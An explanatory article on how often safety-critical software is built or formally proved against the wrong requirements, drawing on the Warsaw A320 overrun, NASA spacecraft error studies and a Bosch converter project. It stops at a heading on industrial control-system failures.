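# How often safety-critical software is built or proved to the wrong requirements

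## What a proof establishes and what an error rate could measure

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people, or destroy something as costly as a spacecraft. It runs flight controls, pacemakers, car brakes and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Engineers check most of it by testing it and reading the code. For a small part of it, they also prove mathematically that the software has some stated property, using a computer program to check every step of the proof. This is called formal verification. Its advantage over testing is that a proof covers every input the stated property applies to, while a test tries only one.

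People still have to write the statement being proved. If they write the wrong one, the proof remains valid but the system can still fail. The computer scientist John Rushby wrote in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) that building software to the wrong requirements seems to be the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. Researchers have counted such errors in spacecraft test records, accident reports, formally verified systems and specifications written by language models. Their counts are hard to interpret without knowing which part of a system's construction a proof covers.

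### From need to code

Airline passengers need the aircraft to stop before the end of the runway. Engineers turn that need into a requirement, which is a condition that must be true in the world. Here, the requirement is that the aircraft can brake once it is on the runway. From the requirement they derive a specification, which describes how the software must behave in terms of the signals it receives and sends. Programmers then write code to meet the specification. Real projects have more stages. For aircraft, Rushby's *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* (2013) describes a chain from a safety goal through requirements for the whole aircraft, each of its functions, the subsystem and the software, and then to code.

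A machine-checked proof normally covers the last link. In Rushby's description, engineers formally describe the software and formally state a claim about it, and a proof tool establishes that software matching the description satisfies the claim. The claim, here called the proven property, can range from the absence of run-time errors to full agreement with a detailed specification. Whether it captures the requirement, and whether the requirement captures the need, are questions for validation, which means checking that engineers are building the right thing. Rushby asks both "Did I truly prove the theorems?" and "Did I prove the right theorems?"

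Some proofs concern an algorithm or a design model that someone then translates into code, so there can also be a gap between what was proved and the program that runs.

### Jackson's formula

The standard way to state what has to hold between these levels comes from the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*. He separates the machine (the computer running the software) from the environment (the part of the world it is there to affect). The two meet only at certain events and states that belong to both, such as a sensor switching on or a motor starting. Requirements concern the environment, often parts of it that the machine cannot touch or sense directly. A specification may mention only what the two share. Something has to bridge the distance, and that something is a set of facts about the environment:

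$$E, S \vdash R$$

*E* stands for the assumptions about the environment, *S* for the specification and *R* for the requirement. The symbol in the middle means that *R* can be deduced from *E* and *S*, so if the environment is as *E* describes and the machine behaves as *S* describes, the requirement is met. Jackson insists that the deduction use no other knowledge of the environment. Any unstated fact the argument depends on belongs in *E*, where somebody can check it.

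His running example is a lift. The requirement is that the car should rise to a floor and stop there. The machine cannot observe the car's position, but it can start and stop the motor and read a sensor at each floor. The specification is to start the motor upwards, wait for the floor's sensor to come on, and stop the motor. This works because of two facts about the equipment. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch short. If wear lets the car travel 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches too high and passengers trip. The software has done the same thing as before, and a proof that the code satisfies *S* would still be valid.

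If engineers write *E* and *R* in a formal language too, a tool can check the whole deduction and catch errors of reasoning. It cannot check that *E* is true or that *R* is what people want. Jackson thinks this difficulty is permanent because any general statement about things like runways and lift shafts may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Manufacturers build computers so that their formal descriptions are reliable, but nobody has done this for a runway or a lift shaft.

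### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list of numbers, and specifies that no number in the output may come before a smaller one. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no pair of numbers out of order. A proof tool would correctly accept it. The specification lacks the condition that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. The University of Washington teaching note *Another classic mis-specification* has a version for arrays, in which a loop overwrites the contents with the numbers from 1 to *n*.

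It is easy to repair this only halfway. The quicksort tutorial for F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, proves that the output is in order and that a number occurs in the output exactly when it occurs in the input:

$$\forall l.\ \text{sorted}(\text{sort}\ l) \wedge (\forall i.\ i \in l \Leftrightarrow i \in \text{sort}\ l)$$

The F* tutorial *Case Study* calls this "intentionally a bit weak" because it ignores repeats. A program that turned the list 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 would pass, but if the numbers were payments, one of them would be lost. Requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input may not be enough either, because some uses need records with equal keys to stay in their original order. Whether the specification should require that depends on how people use the result, which nobody can find out by studying the program.

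### The Warsaw overrun

The mistake in the sorting requirement is easy to see once someone points it out, because everyone knows what sorting means. Mistakes in the requirements for braking an airliner are harder to spot and can be deadly. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board.

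An A320 slows down on the ground with spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway), with thrust reversers on the engines, and with wheel brakes. Reverse thrust in flight is dangerous, so an interlock withholds it until the aircraft is on the ground. No sensor detects "on the ground" as such. The system has to infer it from loads and wheel speeds, and the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions:

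- The spoilers extend if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears are under enough load to compress them (at least 6,300 kg each), or if the wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are under that load.
- The wheel brakes, in their primary mode, work once the wheels on both sides exceed 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

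The crew could not override the conditions on the spoilers and reversers.

Warned of sudden wind changes, the pilots approached nearly 30 knots above the recommended speed for the aircraft's weight, banked to the right against a crosswind. The right main gear touched the runway at 15:33:48, 770 metres past the threshold. The crew selected full reverse four seconds later, but the reversers did not respond. The spoilers and reversers began to work only after the left gear registered contact at 15:33:57, when the aircraft had used 1,525 metres of the 2,800-metre runway. The aircraft crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots.

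*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) estimates that at 149 knots, roughly the aircraft's speed when the nose wheel came down, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of its weight. That left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear, and compressing both shock absorbers takes about 12.6 tonnes. The tyres were also skating on standing water, so the wheels did not spin up to speed. As a result, the aircraft was on the ground for nine seconds without any of the signs its software used to detect a landing.

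In Jackson's terms, *R* is that the aircraft can brake once it is on the runway, and *S* is the set of conditions above. The deduction from *S* to *R* needs an *E* along the lines of "soon after an aircraft touches down, both shock absorbers compress and its wheels spin up". That was false in Warsaw that afternoon. The slip from fact to sign is visible in the crew's own manual, which Ladkin (1995), in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, quotes at length and treats as a specification. There the spoilers extend "at MLG touch down", MLG being the main landing gear, as if touching down and compressing two shock absorbers were the same event. Daniel Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, argues that designers who had stated the critical property in terms of being on the ground might have looked harder at that equivalence. (His account has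 the reversers waiting for signals from the turning wheels. He says it is simplified, and in the official report the reversers depend on the shock absorbers alone.)

The claim about Warsaw is only that a proof of the code against *S* would have succeeded. No proof actually misled anyone, since, as Ladkin notes, the standard for flight software did not require mathematical verification. It is also not settled that the logic caused the accident. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, and listed design features and gaps in the operating manual as influences on the crew's actions. By Leyman's calculation, if the trigger had needed only one main gear and the nose gear, as on the later A330 and A340, the aircraft would have stopped in 2,745 metres, just inside the runway, with no other change. It would have stopped in 2,225 metres if speed and tailwind had been within the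 manual's limits, and in about 2,350 metres without aquaplaning. The accident could therefore reasonably be classified under pilots, requirements or weather.

### How a property can be wrong

A proven property is a wrong property if it can hold while the real requirement fails. It can get that way by several routes.

- **Too weak.** It accepts behaviour that it should reject, like the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies.
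- **Too strong.** It rejects behaviour that it should accept. Often the proof then fails, which at least draws attention to the problem. When the proof succeeds, the software withholds something people need. "Never deploy the reversers unless both shock absorbers are compressed" is a provable property of this sort.
- **Missing.** Nobody wrote down the condition that mattered. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power on the way from Hong Kong to London because fuel was not reaching them. Rushby uses the case to show how software can be correct and still fail. The fuel system gave control to whichever of its two computers it judged healthier, and it chose one that could no longer send commands. The rule for choosing evidently lacked a condition that the winner be able to act. The backups stayed off because the two computers had not both reported failure.
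- **Resting on a false assumption about the environment.** The assumption may even have been true when someone made it. Binary search finds an entry in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the range, and Jon Bentley published a proof of it that a generation of programmers relied on. As Daniel Jackson recounts, Joshua Bloch later traced a bug in Sun's Java library to the step that adds the two ends of the range: on a very large array the sum exceeds the largest integer the machine can represent. The proof assumed that no such overflow would occur, which was reasonable while computer memories were too small to hold an array of that size.

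These overlap, as the reversers show, and they mix two kinds of mistake that studies try to separate. In a requirements error, people miss or misunderstand what must be true in the world, while in a specification error they understand it but write a formal statement that fails to express it. From his own experience, Rushby thinks faulty formalisation is the main worry within formal verification, followed by gaps in what the proof covers and then bugs in the proof tools. As of 2009, he knew of no false theorem from a major tool that had reached wider use.

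### The probability worth knowing

Take a system with a valid machine-checked proof of some property *P*. The quantity of interest is the probability that *P* is a wrong property and that this matters in use:

$$\Pr(\text{at some time in service, } R \text{ fails while } P \text{ holds} \mid P \text{ is proved})$$

The words "in service" exclude harmless mistakes, which are common. Other people have found flaws in some of Rushby's own formal specifications, and by his account none of them invalidated the theorems he had claimed. The definition does include wrong requirements, which Rushby leaves out when he assesses formal verification. He argues that the software worth verifying this way is usually a small safety monitor whose requirements come directly from the safety case for the whole system, so an error there discredits far more than the proof. That division of labour is sensible for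 engineers, but it is less help to someone deciding how much to trust a verified system, for whom an error in the safety case is as bad as any other. A related quantity, the probability of perfection, also counts failures that come from the code.

Most studies instead report the share of recorded failures or defects that somebody attributed to requirements or specification. Daniel Jackson cites an analysis by Donald MacKenzie in which coding errors appeared as causes of only 3% of fatal accidents blamed on software, and Rushby traces all aircraft incidents due to software to flawed requirements. Such figures leave out systems that never went wrong, so a share can be close to 100% even where failures of any kind are very rare. Prevalence is the fraction of systems, or of specifications, that contain at least one requirements or specification error. Rushby mentions that when researchers ran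 tools over a number of specifications in the notation Z, some of them of industrial significance, most turned out to contain flaws. Prevalence has the right sort of denominator, but it includes errors that would never have hurt anyone, and it goes up the harder somebody looks.

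## Voyager and Galileo: 387 software errors found in testing

One figure quoted for the share of software errors that come from requirements is based on spacecraft. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 387 errors in the software of Voyager and Galileo, two projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Voyager launched two probes to the outer planets in 1977, and Galileo left for Jupiter in 1989. Engineers found the errors during integration and system testing, the late stage at which they join separately built parts and run the whole system. Lutz wanted to know why so many dangerous errors survived until so late in development.

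An error counted as dangerous, or "safety-related", if its effects were potentially significant or catastrophic, according to Adrian Colyer's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of the paper under almost the same title. Voyager had 87 such errors and Galileo had 122. Together these are 209 of the 387 errors, or 54%, leaving 178 for comparison. Neither spacecraft carried people, so the danger was to the mission. Testing caught all of these errors before the software went into service, so the rating describes what they could have done in flight. The category is broad, since it includes more than half of all the errors, and most of the errors in it were probably well short of disastrous.

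### From program fault to process flaw

Lutz traced each error through three levels. The program fault is what was wrong with the software. The human error is the mistake that led to the fault, such as misreading the specification of an interface. The process flaw is something about the way the project worked that made the human error more likely. Cramer (2022), in *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships*, reviews a 1991 paper by Nakajo and Kume that similarly traced about 700 errors in four commercial measuring and control products from system failure back to program fault, human error and flaws in the "work system".

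Lutz sorted the safety-related program faults into four kinds:

- Behavioural faults, where the software has the function it needs but performs it wrongly, so that it departs from its functional requirements.
- Operating faults, where the software omits an operation it needs. Often the missing operation is a check that incoming data are reasonable.
- Conditional faults, which nearly always consist of a wrong value in a condition or limit.
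- Interface faults, where the software interacts incorrectly with another part of the system.

Functional faults are divided into behavioural, operating and conditional faults. Behavioural faults are the most common kind, and Colyer puts them at 52% of Voyager's "issues" and 47% of Galileo's. "Issues" could mean all the safety-related errors on each spacecraft or only the functional faults among them. If it means only the functional faults, behavioural faults would be well under half of the safety-related total.

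Conditional faults were the most likely to be safety-related, at 73% compared with 54% of all 387 errors. This makes sense for software that controls equipment, because a condition or limit often determines when the software acts, as in the braking logic at Warsaw.

Lutz found that the main human error behind the functional faults was in recognising requirements, which means that somebody failed to understand what the software had to do. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from miscommunication between a development team and people outside it, often between software developers and systems engineers. Misunderstandings within a team caused far fewer of them.

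Lutz looked for process flaws in how the project controlled the system's complexity and in how people communicated and developed the software. The most common control flaw behind safety-related interface faults was that engineers had not adequately identified or understood the interfaces. Hardware behaviour went undocumented, hardware and software teams talked too little, and interface specifications either did not exist or did not reach the people who needed them. The most common flaw behind the functional faults was a requirement that nobody had identified. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to accompany safety-related functional faults as other functional faults.

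The errors that were not safety-related came more often from inadequacies in design, which begins once engineers have decided what the software should do.

### One error, three causes

An invented example shows how the classification works. A module reads the pressure in a fuel tank and closes a valve if the reading passes a limit. Whenever a nearby heater switches on, electrical interference makes the sensor report an implausibly high pressure for a few milliseconds. During a test, the heater switches on during an engine burn, so the module closes the valve and the engine stops.

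The program fault is an operating fault, because the module does not check whether the reading is reasonable. The human error is that the programmer did not realise the module needed such a check. The process flaw is that the hardware engineers knew about the interference but never wrote it down, so no requirement mentioned it. The same error can therefore be correctly recorded as an omission in the code in a count of program faults, or as a missing requirement in a count of process flaws.

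The chain of causes also has no natural end. According to Cramer, Nakajo and Kume's version goes one step past flaws in the work system, to inappropriate management of that system. Anyone who always traced errors that far back could blame nearly all of them on management. The percentage of errors attributed to requirements therefore depends on how far back the person counting chose to trace them.

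A proof that the module meets its specification would have succeeded, because the specification says to close the valve whenever the reading exceeds the limit, and the module does that. The fault lies in an assumption about the environment, *E* in Jackson's formula, that the reading always stays close to the true pressure. Lutz cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's list of assumptions that often prove false in control systems. Two of them are that the specification is correct and that engineers can realistically predict the conditions in which the software will run, including brief electrical disturbances of this kind.

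### What "caused by requirements" means

Lutz blames requirements for faults in which the code departs from its requirements. This makes sense because "requirement" can mean either what the spacecraft needs or what the requirements document says. A program can agree with everything in the document and still not do what the spacecraft needs, because the document left something out. It can also depart from the document because the programmer misunderstood a sentence in it. Both can appear as behavioural faults, and both can count as errors in recognising requirements.

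A proof against the documented requirements can expose a programmer's misreading of them, as long as whoever wrote the formal specification read them correctly, but it cannot expose a condition that the document lacks. If the same person wrote the specification and the code, or if the programmer and the specification writer asked the same misinformed colleague, the specification could easily contain the same mistake as the code, and the proof would succeed. So the "nearly half" of recognition errors that involved missing requirements is a rough guide to how many a proof could not have exposed. It is probably an underestimate, since some of the misunderstandings would have spread to the specification too.

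Whether a proof would catch a wrong limit also depends on where the error began. It would catch a programmer's mistake in entering a pressure that the document gave correctly, but if the document gave the wrong pressure and the software used it, the proof would succeed. The 73% figure includes both kinds of conditional fault, so it doesn't show how many a proof would have caught.

A later textbook published by Packt groups the errors differently. It credits Lutz with finding that misunderstood interface requirements and a lack of detailed requirements for robustness led to 44% of all logged safety-related errors. Robustness here means coping with events such as an out-of-range or missing input. The 44% excludes requirements that were wrong about normal operation, so it is not a total for requirements errors. It is consistent with the behavioural figures of 52% and 47%, which classify errors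 by what the software did wrong rather than by cause.

### What Lutz proposed

Lutz drew six recommendations from the count. Engineers should concentrate on the interfaces between software and system, identify hazards early in the analysis of requirements, and pass on every change in requirements to the development and test teams. Teams should talk to each other informally, so that knowledge does not stay within one team. Projects should use formal specification techniques alongside ordinary language. They should also write requirements for "defensive design", such as checks on inputs, protection against overflow and planned behaviour in unexpected conditions.

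In Jackson's terms, defensive design moves part of the burden from *E* to *S*. Suppose the specification requires the valve to close only after three successive pressure readings exceed the limit. The safety argument can then rest on the weaker assumption that interference never lasts for three readings, rather than on every reading being accurate. Somebody still has to establish that this assumption holds and that the valve can safely stay open that long when the pressure really is rising.

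Lutz's companion paper, *Targeting Safety-Related Errors During Software Requirements Analysis* (1993), is about catching these errors while engineers are still working out the requirements. In *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, which Lutz put into plain English, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues ask whether the specification gives a response to out-of-range values for every input, and to an expected input that does not arrive. If the response to a missing input is a timeout, they ask how long it is and when the software starts counting. A reader can check a document against these questions before any code exists, and the first would have exposed the gap in the valve's specification. Such a checklist works best for omissions that recur from one system to the next. It would help less with a peculiarity of one spacecraft that no one had thought to ask about.

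Formal specification is the recommendation closest to formal verification, though it does not require a proof about code. Writing a requirement in a precise notation can expose gaps and contradictions. Lutz later tried this with Yoko Ampo, and Lutz's *Publications* lists their 1994 experience report on using formal methods to analyse the requirements of critical spacecraft software. The 1993 count is good evidence about where to look for errors, but weaker evidence that the six remedies work. To show that, Lutz would have needed similar projects that had adopted them.

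### How far the results reach

The same laboratory built both spacecraft, using the engineering practices of the 1970s and 1980s. Some evidence suggests that the pattern outlasted those practices. NASA (2013) reported on a review that attributed most of 130 root causes to inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, and a minority to coding errors. However, this evidence comes from the same agency, and the review's finding groups requirements with design, which Lutz separated.

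The stage of testing also affects the mix of errors. Engineers normally test modules one by one and remove many of the mistakes inside them before assembling the whole system. Interface errors and misunderstood requirements will therefore make up a larger share of what remains than they would in a count that began with the first line of code. But system testing can also undercount requirements errors, because it reveals a missing requirement only if a test happens to create the situation the requirement should have covered and somebody notices that the result is wrong. The 387 errors don't include omissions that no test exposed. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

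The paper has one author, and nothing in Colyer's account suggests that a second person independently classified the causes of the same errors to see how often the two agreed. Another analyst might well have classified some errors differently, because telling whether a programmer misunderstood a requirement or understood it but implemented it badly depends on what the programmer was thinking, often years earlier.

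The comparison between safety-related and other errors is more reliable than the individual percentages. Both groups came from the same projects and went through the same tests, so any peculiarity of the laboratory or the period should affect both. If Lutz attributed errors to requirements too readily, she presumably did so for both groups. The main worry is that engineers may have investigated the safety-related errors more thoroughly. A longer investigation is more likely to trace an error beyond the faulty code to a missing requirement, which could produce some of the difference. Only a strong effect of this kind would explain all of it, so the conclusion that safety-related errors tend to arise differently from others seems reasonably secure. The share of requirements errors in an ordinary bug database is therefore a poor guide to their share among dangerous errors, and is likely to be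 too low.

The error counts alone can't show how often a requirement is wrong, because that also depends on how many requirements the two projects had. A hundred requirements errors would mean one requirement in five was wrong if there were 500 requirements, but one in 500 if there were 50,000. The counts also can't show what share of systems have requirements errors. Both projects had them when system testing began, but two projects are too few to tell us much about the rest. Even if only 22% of all such projects had requirements errors at that stage, two picked at random would both have them about 5% of the time, and Lutz did not pick these two at random.

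Even a good estimate of that prevalence would describe software before engineers corrected the errors they found. Colyer points out that one could call the development process effective, because it caught these problems before the software went into use. Someone relying on a finished system needs to know what problems remained. Some did remain on Galileo, which is one of seven spacecraft on which Lutz and Mikulski (2003) later studied unanticipated, critical changes to requirements.

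## Later spacecraft and a Bosch power converter: requirements problems in project records

Lutz's count of 387 errors on Voyager and Galileo covers only the period before launch, so it can't show which requirements problems the testers missed. Lutz and Inés Mikulski, another engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, later studied spacecraft in flight. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* uses two sets of anomaly reports. One had 326 reports from the integration and system testing of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers, which launched in 2003. The other had 189 reports from seven spacecraft already in operation, including Galileo, the Saturn mission Cassini, and two Mars probes that never completed their missions.

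Testers or operators write an anomaly report whenever the system does something they did not expect, even if the software turns out to be right. The reports therefore include misunderstandings and near misses that an ordinary bug database would leave out. Lutz and Mikulski used only those reports on the spacecraft in flight that the projects had rated as critical. They used every available report on the rovers, because few of those had a rating yet.

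### How they classified each anomaly

Their method was an adaptation of Orthogonal Defect Classification, a scheme from IBM that describes each defect by several separate attributes. Besides the activity under way at the time, such as system testing or flight operations, they recorded three things:

- The trigger is the condition that had to exist for the anomaly to appear, such as a hardware failure.
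- The target is what somebody fixed, such as the flight software, the software on the ground, or the documents and procedures.
- The type is the nature of the fix, such as a new function, a changed starting value or a new procedure.

One spacecraft's solar panel was too damaged to deploy properly. Although the trigger was in the hardware, the target of the fix was the flight software, because nobody could repair the panel in space.

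In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski each coded every report alone. They then looked at each other's answers, corrected any clear mistakes of their own, and settled the remaining disagreements in discussion. This is an improvement on the 1993 count, which has one author, although they do not report how often their first answers agreed.

Where an anomaly led to several fixes, their rule was to classify only one of them, for instance the first. One anomaly led to a temporary change of procedure and then a permanent software change, so that rule would put it under procedures. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova (2012), in *Exploring the missing link*, followed every fix on a different NASA mission and found that 26% of failures needed changes to more than one kind of artefact, such as code and requirements. The spacecraft counts for flight software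 may therefore be somewhat low.

### Four patterns

Lutz and Mikulski found four ways in which an anomaly revealed something about requirements.

In the first, engineers discovered a new requirement and changed the software to meet it. For example, they found during rover testing that the software had to re-enable a reset driver during a reboot.

In the second, they discovered a new requirement but met it with an operating procedure. One spacecraft had a problem when two streams of data went out at once, so the operators made it a rule to send one at a time. Such a rule avoids the risk of altering flight software, but it works only if the staff remember it, possibly for years. In an enlarged set of 199 critical in-flight anomalies, 17 involved an existing procedure that nobody had followed.

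The third and fourth patterns are confusions, in which the software met its requirements but surprised the people using it. Sometimes the project improved the documents. For example, one project added a command's behaviour to its flight rules after operators misunderstood what the command would do and battery power dropped. In other cases the project changed nothing. A rover tester expected a switched-off component to reject commands, but it carried them out when it restarted, as required. On another spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument cover and "stow" meant opening or removing it.

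The table gives the counts, along with those for the larger set of rover reports that Lutz and Mikulski analysed a year later in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004).

| Pattern | Rover tests, 326 reports | Rover tests, 463 reports | Critical in flight, 189 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requirement, software changed | 35 | 46 | 11 |
| New requirement, procedure changed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
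| Confusion, documents changed | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Confusion, nothing changed | 22 | 26 | 4 |
| All four | 65 (20%) | 80 (17%) | 25 (13%) |

The 20% figure from testing covers anomalies of every severity on one project, while the 13% figure from flight covers only critical anomalies on seven spacecraft, so the difference doesn't show that requirements problems get rarer after launch. The flight figure also depends heavily on two of the seven spacecraft, which accounted for 120 of the 199 anomalies in the enlarged flight set.

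None of the four patterns covers a requirement that was wrong until somebody corrected it, so the rover figures could miss some requirements errors. The totals also include confusions, which are a different problem from a wrong property. If the software does what people need but an operator misunderstands it, a proof against the requirements still proves the right thing. Without the confusions, the totals fall to 38 of 326 rover reports (12%) and 18 of 189 flight reports (10%). Excluding all of them is debatable, because a requirement that "deploy" should close a cover may just be a bad requirement.

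### The same eleven anomalies as 6%, 25% or 31%

Of the 189 critical in-flight anomalies, 11 (6%) led to a new requirement for the flight software. Only 44 of the 189 led to any work on the flight software, and the 11 are 25% of those. They are 31% of the 35 that Lutz and Mikulski could attribute to a change in requirements, design or code. The 6% figure is a share of critical anomalies of every kind, while the other two are shares of anomalies that people dealt with by changing flight software, which is closer to what most readers would take "software failure" to mean.

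The percentage for the rover tests also depends on which reports are counted. The 46 new software requirements are 10% of the 463 reports, or 21% of the 218 that led to a change in flight software.

The numerator also depends on what counts as a requirement. Of the 199 anomalies in the enlarged flight set, 41 led to a new or updated procedure. Lutz and Mikulski had counted only seven procedural fixes as new requirements in the smaller set. Counting every gap in the procedures as a missing requirement on the system and its operators would add the 41 to the 11, giving 52 of 199, or 26%. That is probably too high, since some of these procedures concerned ground equipment or routine data handling. But the share depends more on how broadly "requirement" is defined than on whether the total is 189 or 199 reports.

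### Requirements that changed after launch

In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski looked more closely at the 44 anomalies that led to work on flight software. Fifteen led to changes in the code alone, 11 to new requirements and nine to design changes. Two came from faulty patches. For one anomaly, the operators only had to send an existing emergency command, and for another, the project decided against a fix. The other five could not be classified because their reports lacked the necessary information.

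All 11 changes to requirements added something, and none corrected an old requirement that had been wrong. Seven dealt with rare events: three overflows, an unusual path through the code, the use of obsolete data, a request for data just as it became unavailable, and a burst of debris that temporarily stopped a spacecraft from working out its position. The other four compensated for hardware problems, such as the damaged solar panel or an antenna that caused noise in nearby sensors and made the software reset equipment unnecessarily.

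This surprised Lutz and Mikulski, who took it as a sign that testing was removing requirements defects well before launch. Their explanation is plausible, since tests are better at exposing a wrong requirement than a missing one. But 11 cases are few. Even if one in five such changes corrected a wrong requirement, there would be about a 9% chance of finding none among 11.

Code was the largest single category among the 44. In *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes*, Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2016) report a similar result from the mission on which they traced fixes, based on about 2,500 reports of software not conforming to its requirements. Requirements faults were among the three most common types overall, but their share fell once the software was in orbit. Coding faults caused 53% of the problems found there, though only roughly 75 reports, 3% of the total, came from orbit. Coding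 faults also caused almost half of the safety-critical failures.

These results count against the idea that careful projects get the code right and fail only on requirements. They also suggest that proofs about code could prevent many failures in flight. It is unclear how many, because a "code fix" in Lutz and Mikulski's list could be an adjustment to a timeout, and the mistake could have been in the specification too, as with the wrong limits on Voyager and Galileo.

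### Needs that nobody foresaw

Lutz and Mikulski doubted that developers could easily have prevented the 11 changes by handling requirements differently. Such omissions can still be counted as errors. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova treat a missing requirement as a fault of omission, whether or not anyone could have known it was needed.

Whether to count needs that no reasonable effort would have revealed depends on the purpose of the count. A manager who wants to improve a team's work should leave them out, because the team could not have done anything about them. Someone deciding how far to trust a proof should include them. If debris blinds a spacecraft and the software's specification did not cover debris, a proof that the software meets that specification gives no protection, even if the developers could not have foreseen the problem. In Jackson's terms, an assumption in *E* about what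 the spacecraft would encounter was false.

It is also unclear what "could have foreseen" means. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the particular sequence in which both redundant units failed and a message queue overflowed. But overflow is a well-known kind of failure, and Lutz recommended protecting against it in 1993. Trying to prove that the queue could never overflow would have forced someone to write down how many messages might arrive, and perhaps to ask what happens when both units fail. The three overflows therefore look more foreseeable than the debris. Lutz and Mikulski thought that thorough analysis of hazards and failure scenarios would be worthwhile, given that seven of the 11 changes followed rare events.

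However, not every new need belongs in the count, because people also change their minds about what they want. Lutz and Mikulski left out planned updates for this reason, such as new software for the next phase of a mission. This is a large problem in project records. Shape of Code's *Example of an initial analysis of some new NASA data* (2025) looks at 1,934 fault reports from the development and testing of software for a NASA space mission, and 63% of them were change requests. A reasonable test is whether, at launch, people would have wanted the behaviour if someone had described the situation to them. They would surely have wanted the spacecraft to survive the debris, so that requirement was missing all along. If they would have considered the risk and accepted it because protection cost too much, the omission was a gamble rather than a mistake. The proof would have been no more useful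 to them in that case, but they would have known about the gap.

### The Bosch power converter

The 1993 count and the later spacecraft studies don't give the number of requirements, but a study of a car-parts project at Bosch does. In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski (2016) analysed 588 reports of requirements defects from four and a half years of work on a DC-to-DC converter for a mild hybrid vehicle. The converter changes direct current from one voltage to another. About 50 people worked on the project, five of them responsible for the system requirements, and they produced 25 versions of the software.

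The team reviewed each system requirement before design work began on it, with a tester present. Those reviews found 509 of the defects. The other 79 turned up later. Langenfeld and colleagues sorted all of them by the qualities that an industry standard, IEEE 830, expects of a requirements document:

| Defect class | All reports | Found in requirements review | Found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 205 | 175 | 30 |
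| Incomplete | 154 | 135 | 19 |
| Not modifiable (hard to change safely) | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| Ambiguous | 48 | 41 | 7 |
| Not traceable (poorly linked to related documents) | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Inconsistent | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Not verifiable | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Not ranked by importance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 588 | 509 | 79 |

Incorrect and incomplete requirements account for 61% of the reports. Many were slips familiar to programmers. Engineers entered a plausible value to run a test, then forgot to replace it when they learned the real one. A requirement about a cooling fan lacked a note that it applied only to versions of the converter with a fan. Seven of the defects found late were calculations with a wrong sign or the wrong comparison, such as "less than" instead of "greater than".

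More than half of the late defects were found only in system tests or in tests on a vehicle. The one that took the most work to fix, 86 hours, was an inconsistency among 16 requirements, spread over several documents, about how error signals interact. Among the serious defects, inconsistencies were the most likely to escape review, and nine of 31 did. Langenfeld and colleagues recommend automated tools for finding inconsistencies. Formal methods can detect this kind of requirements defect even when nobody knows what the customer really wants.

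The project had around 2,000 system requirements by the end, or about 29 defect reports for every 100 requirements. Elsewhere in the paper the number of requirements is "more than 1600", which would raise the rate to as many as 37. About four or five defects per 100 requirements escaped the requirements review. Of these late defects, 65, or three to four per 100 requirements, were incorrect, incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent requirements, which could plausibly lead someone to prove the wrong property.

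These are rates of reports, not the share of requirements that were defective, because one requirement could have several reports and one report could concern several requirements. The 2,000 is the number of requirements at the end, while the reports also cover earlier requirements that the team may have dropped. The rates also don't measure danger, because Langenfeld and colleagues recorded the hours needed to fix a defect rather than the harm it could have done.

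The classification of the defects is less reliable than the total. In a check on 16 reports, the raters agreed on 75%, a kappa of 0.57 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). One person classified the defects found in review and another classified those found later, so a difference between the last two columns of the table could come partly from the two people classifying differently. The researchers also tried to classify the human errors behind the defects, as Lutz had done, but gave up because different analysts gave different answers.

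At Bosch, incorrect requirements outnumbered incomplete ones both in review and afterwards, whereas all 11 changes to flight-software requirements on the seven spacecraft filled a gap. Definitions explain part of the difference, since "incorrect" at Bosch includes some harmless slips of wording. But the Bosch reviewers were also checking a document, and many of the omissions they found were visible on the page, such as a parameter with no value. A missing requirement is much harder to notice when nobody has thought of it. The converter was still six months from production when Langenfeld and colleagues wrote, so drivers had not yet had a chance to discover such omissions.

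## Control-system and aerospace incidents sorted by cause

Test records and defect reports include many errors that would never have hurt anyone, so another way to study requirements errors is to start with failures in use and trace their causes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, did this for 34 failures of industrial control systems. Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, later sorted 55 software incidents, most of them in aerospace. HSE attributed 44% of its incidents mainly to inadequate specification. Prokop used a different measure, and judged that extra code could have prevented 40% of the incidents she studied.

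### Failures of industrial control systems

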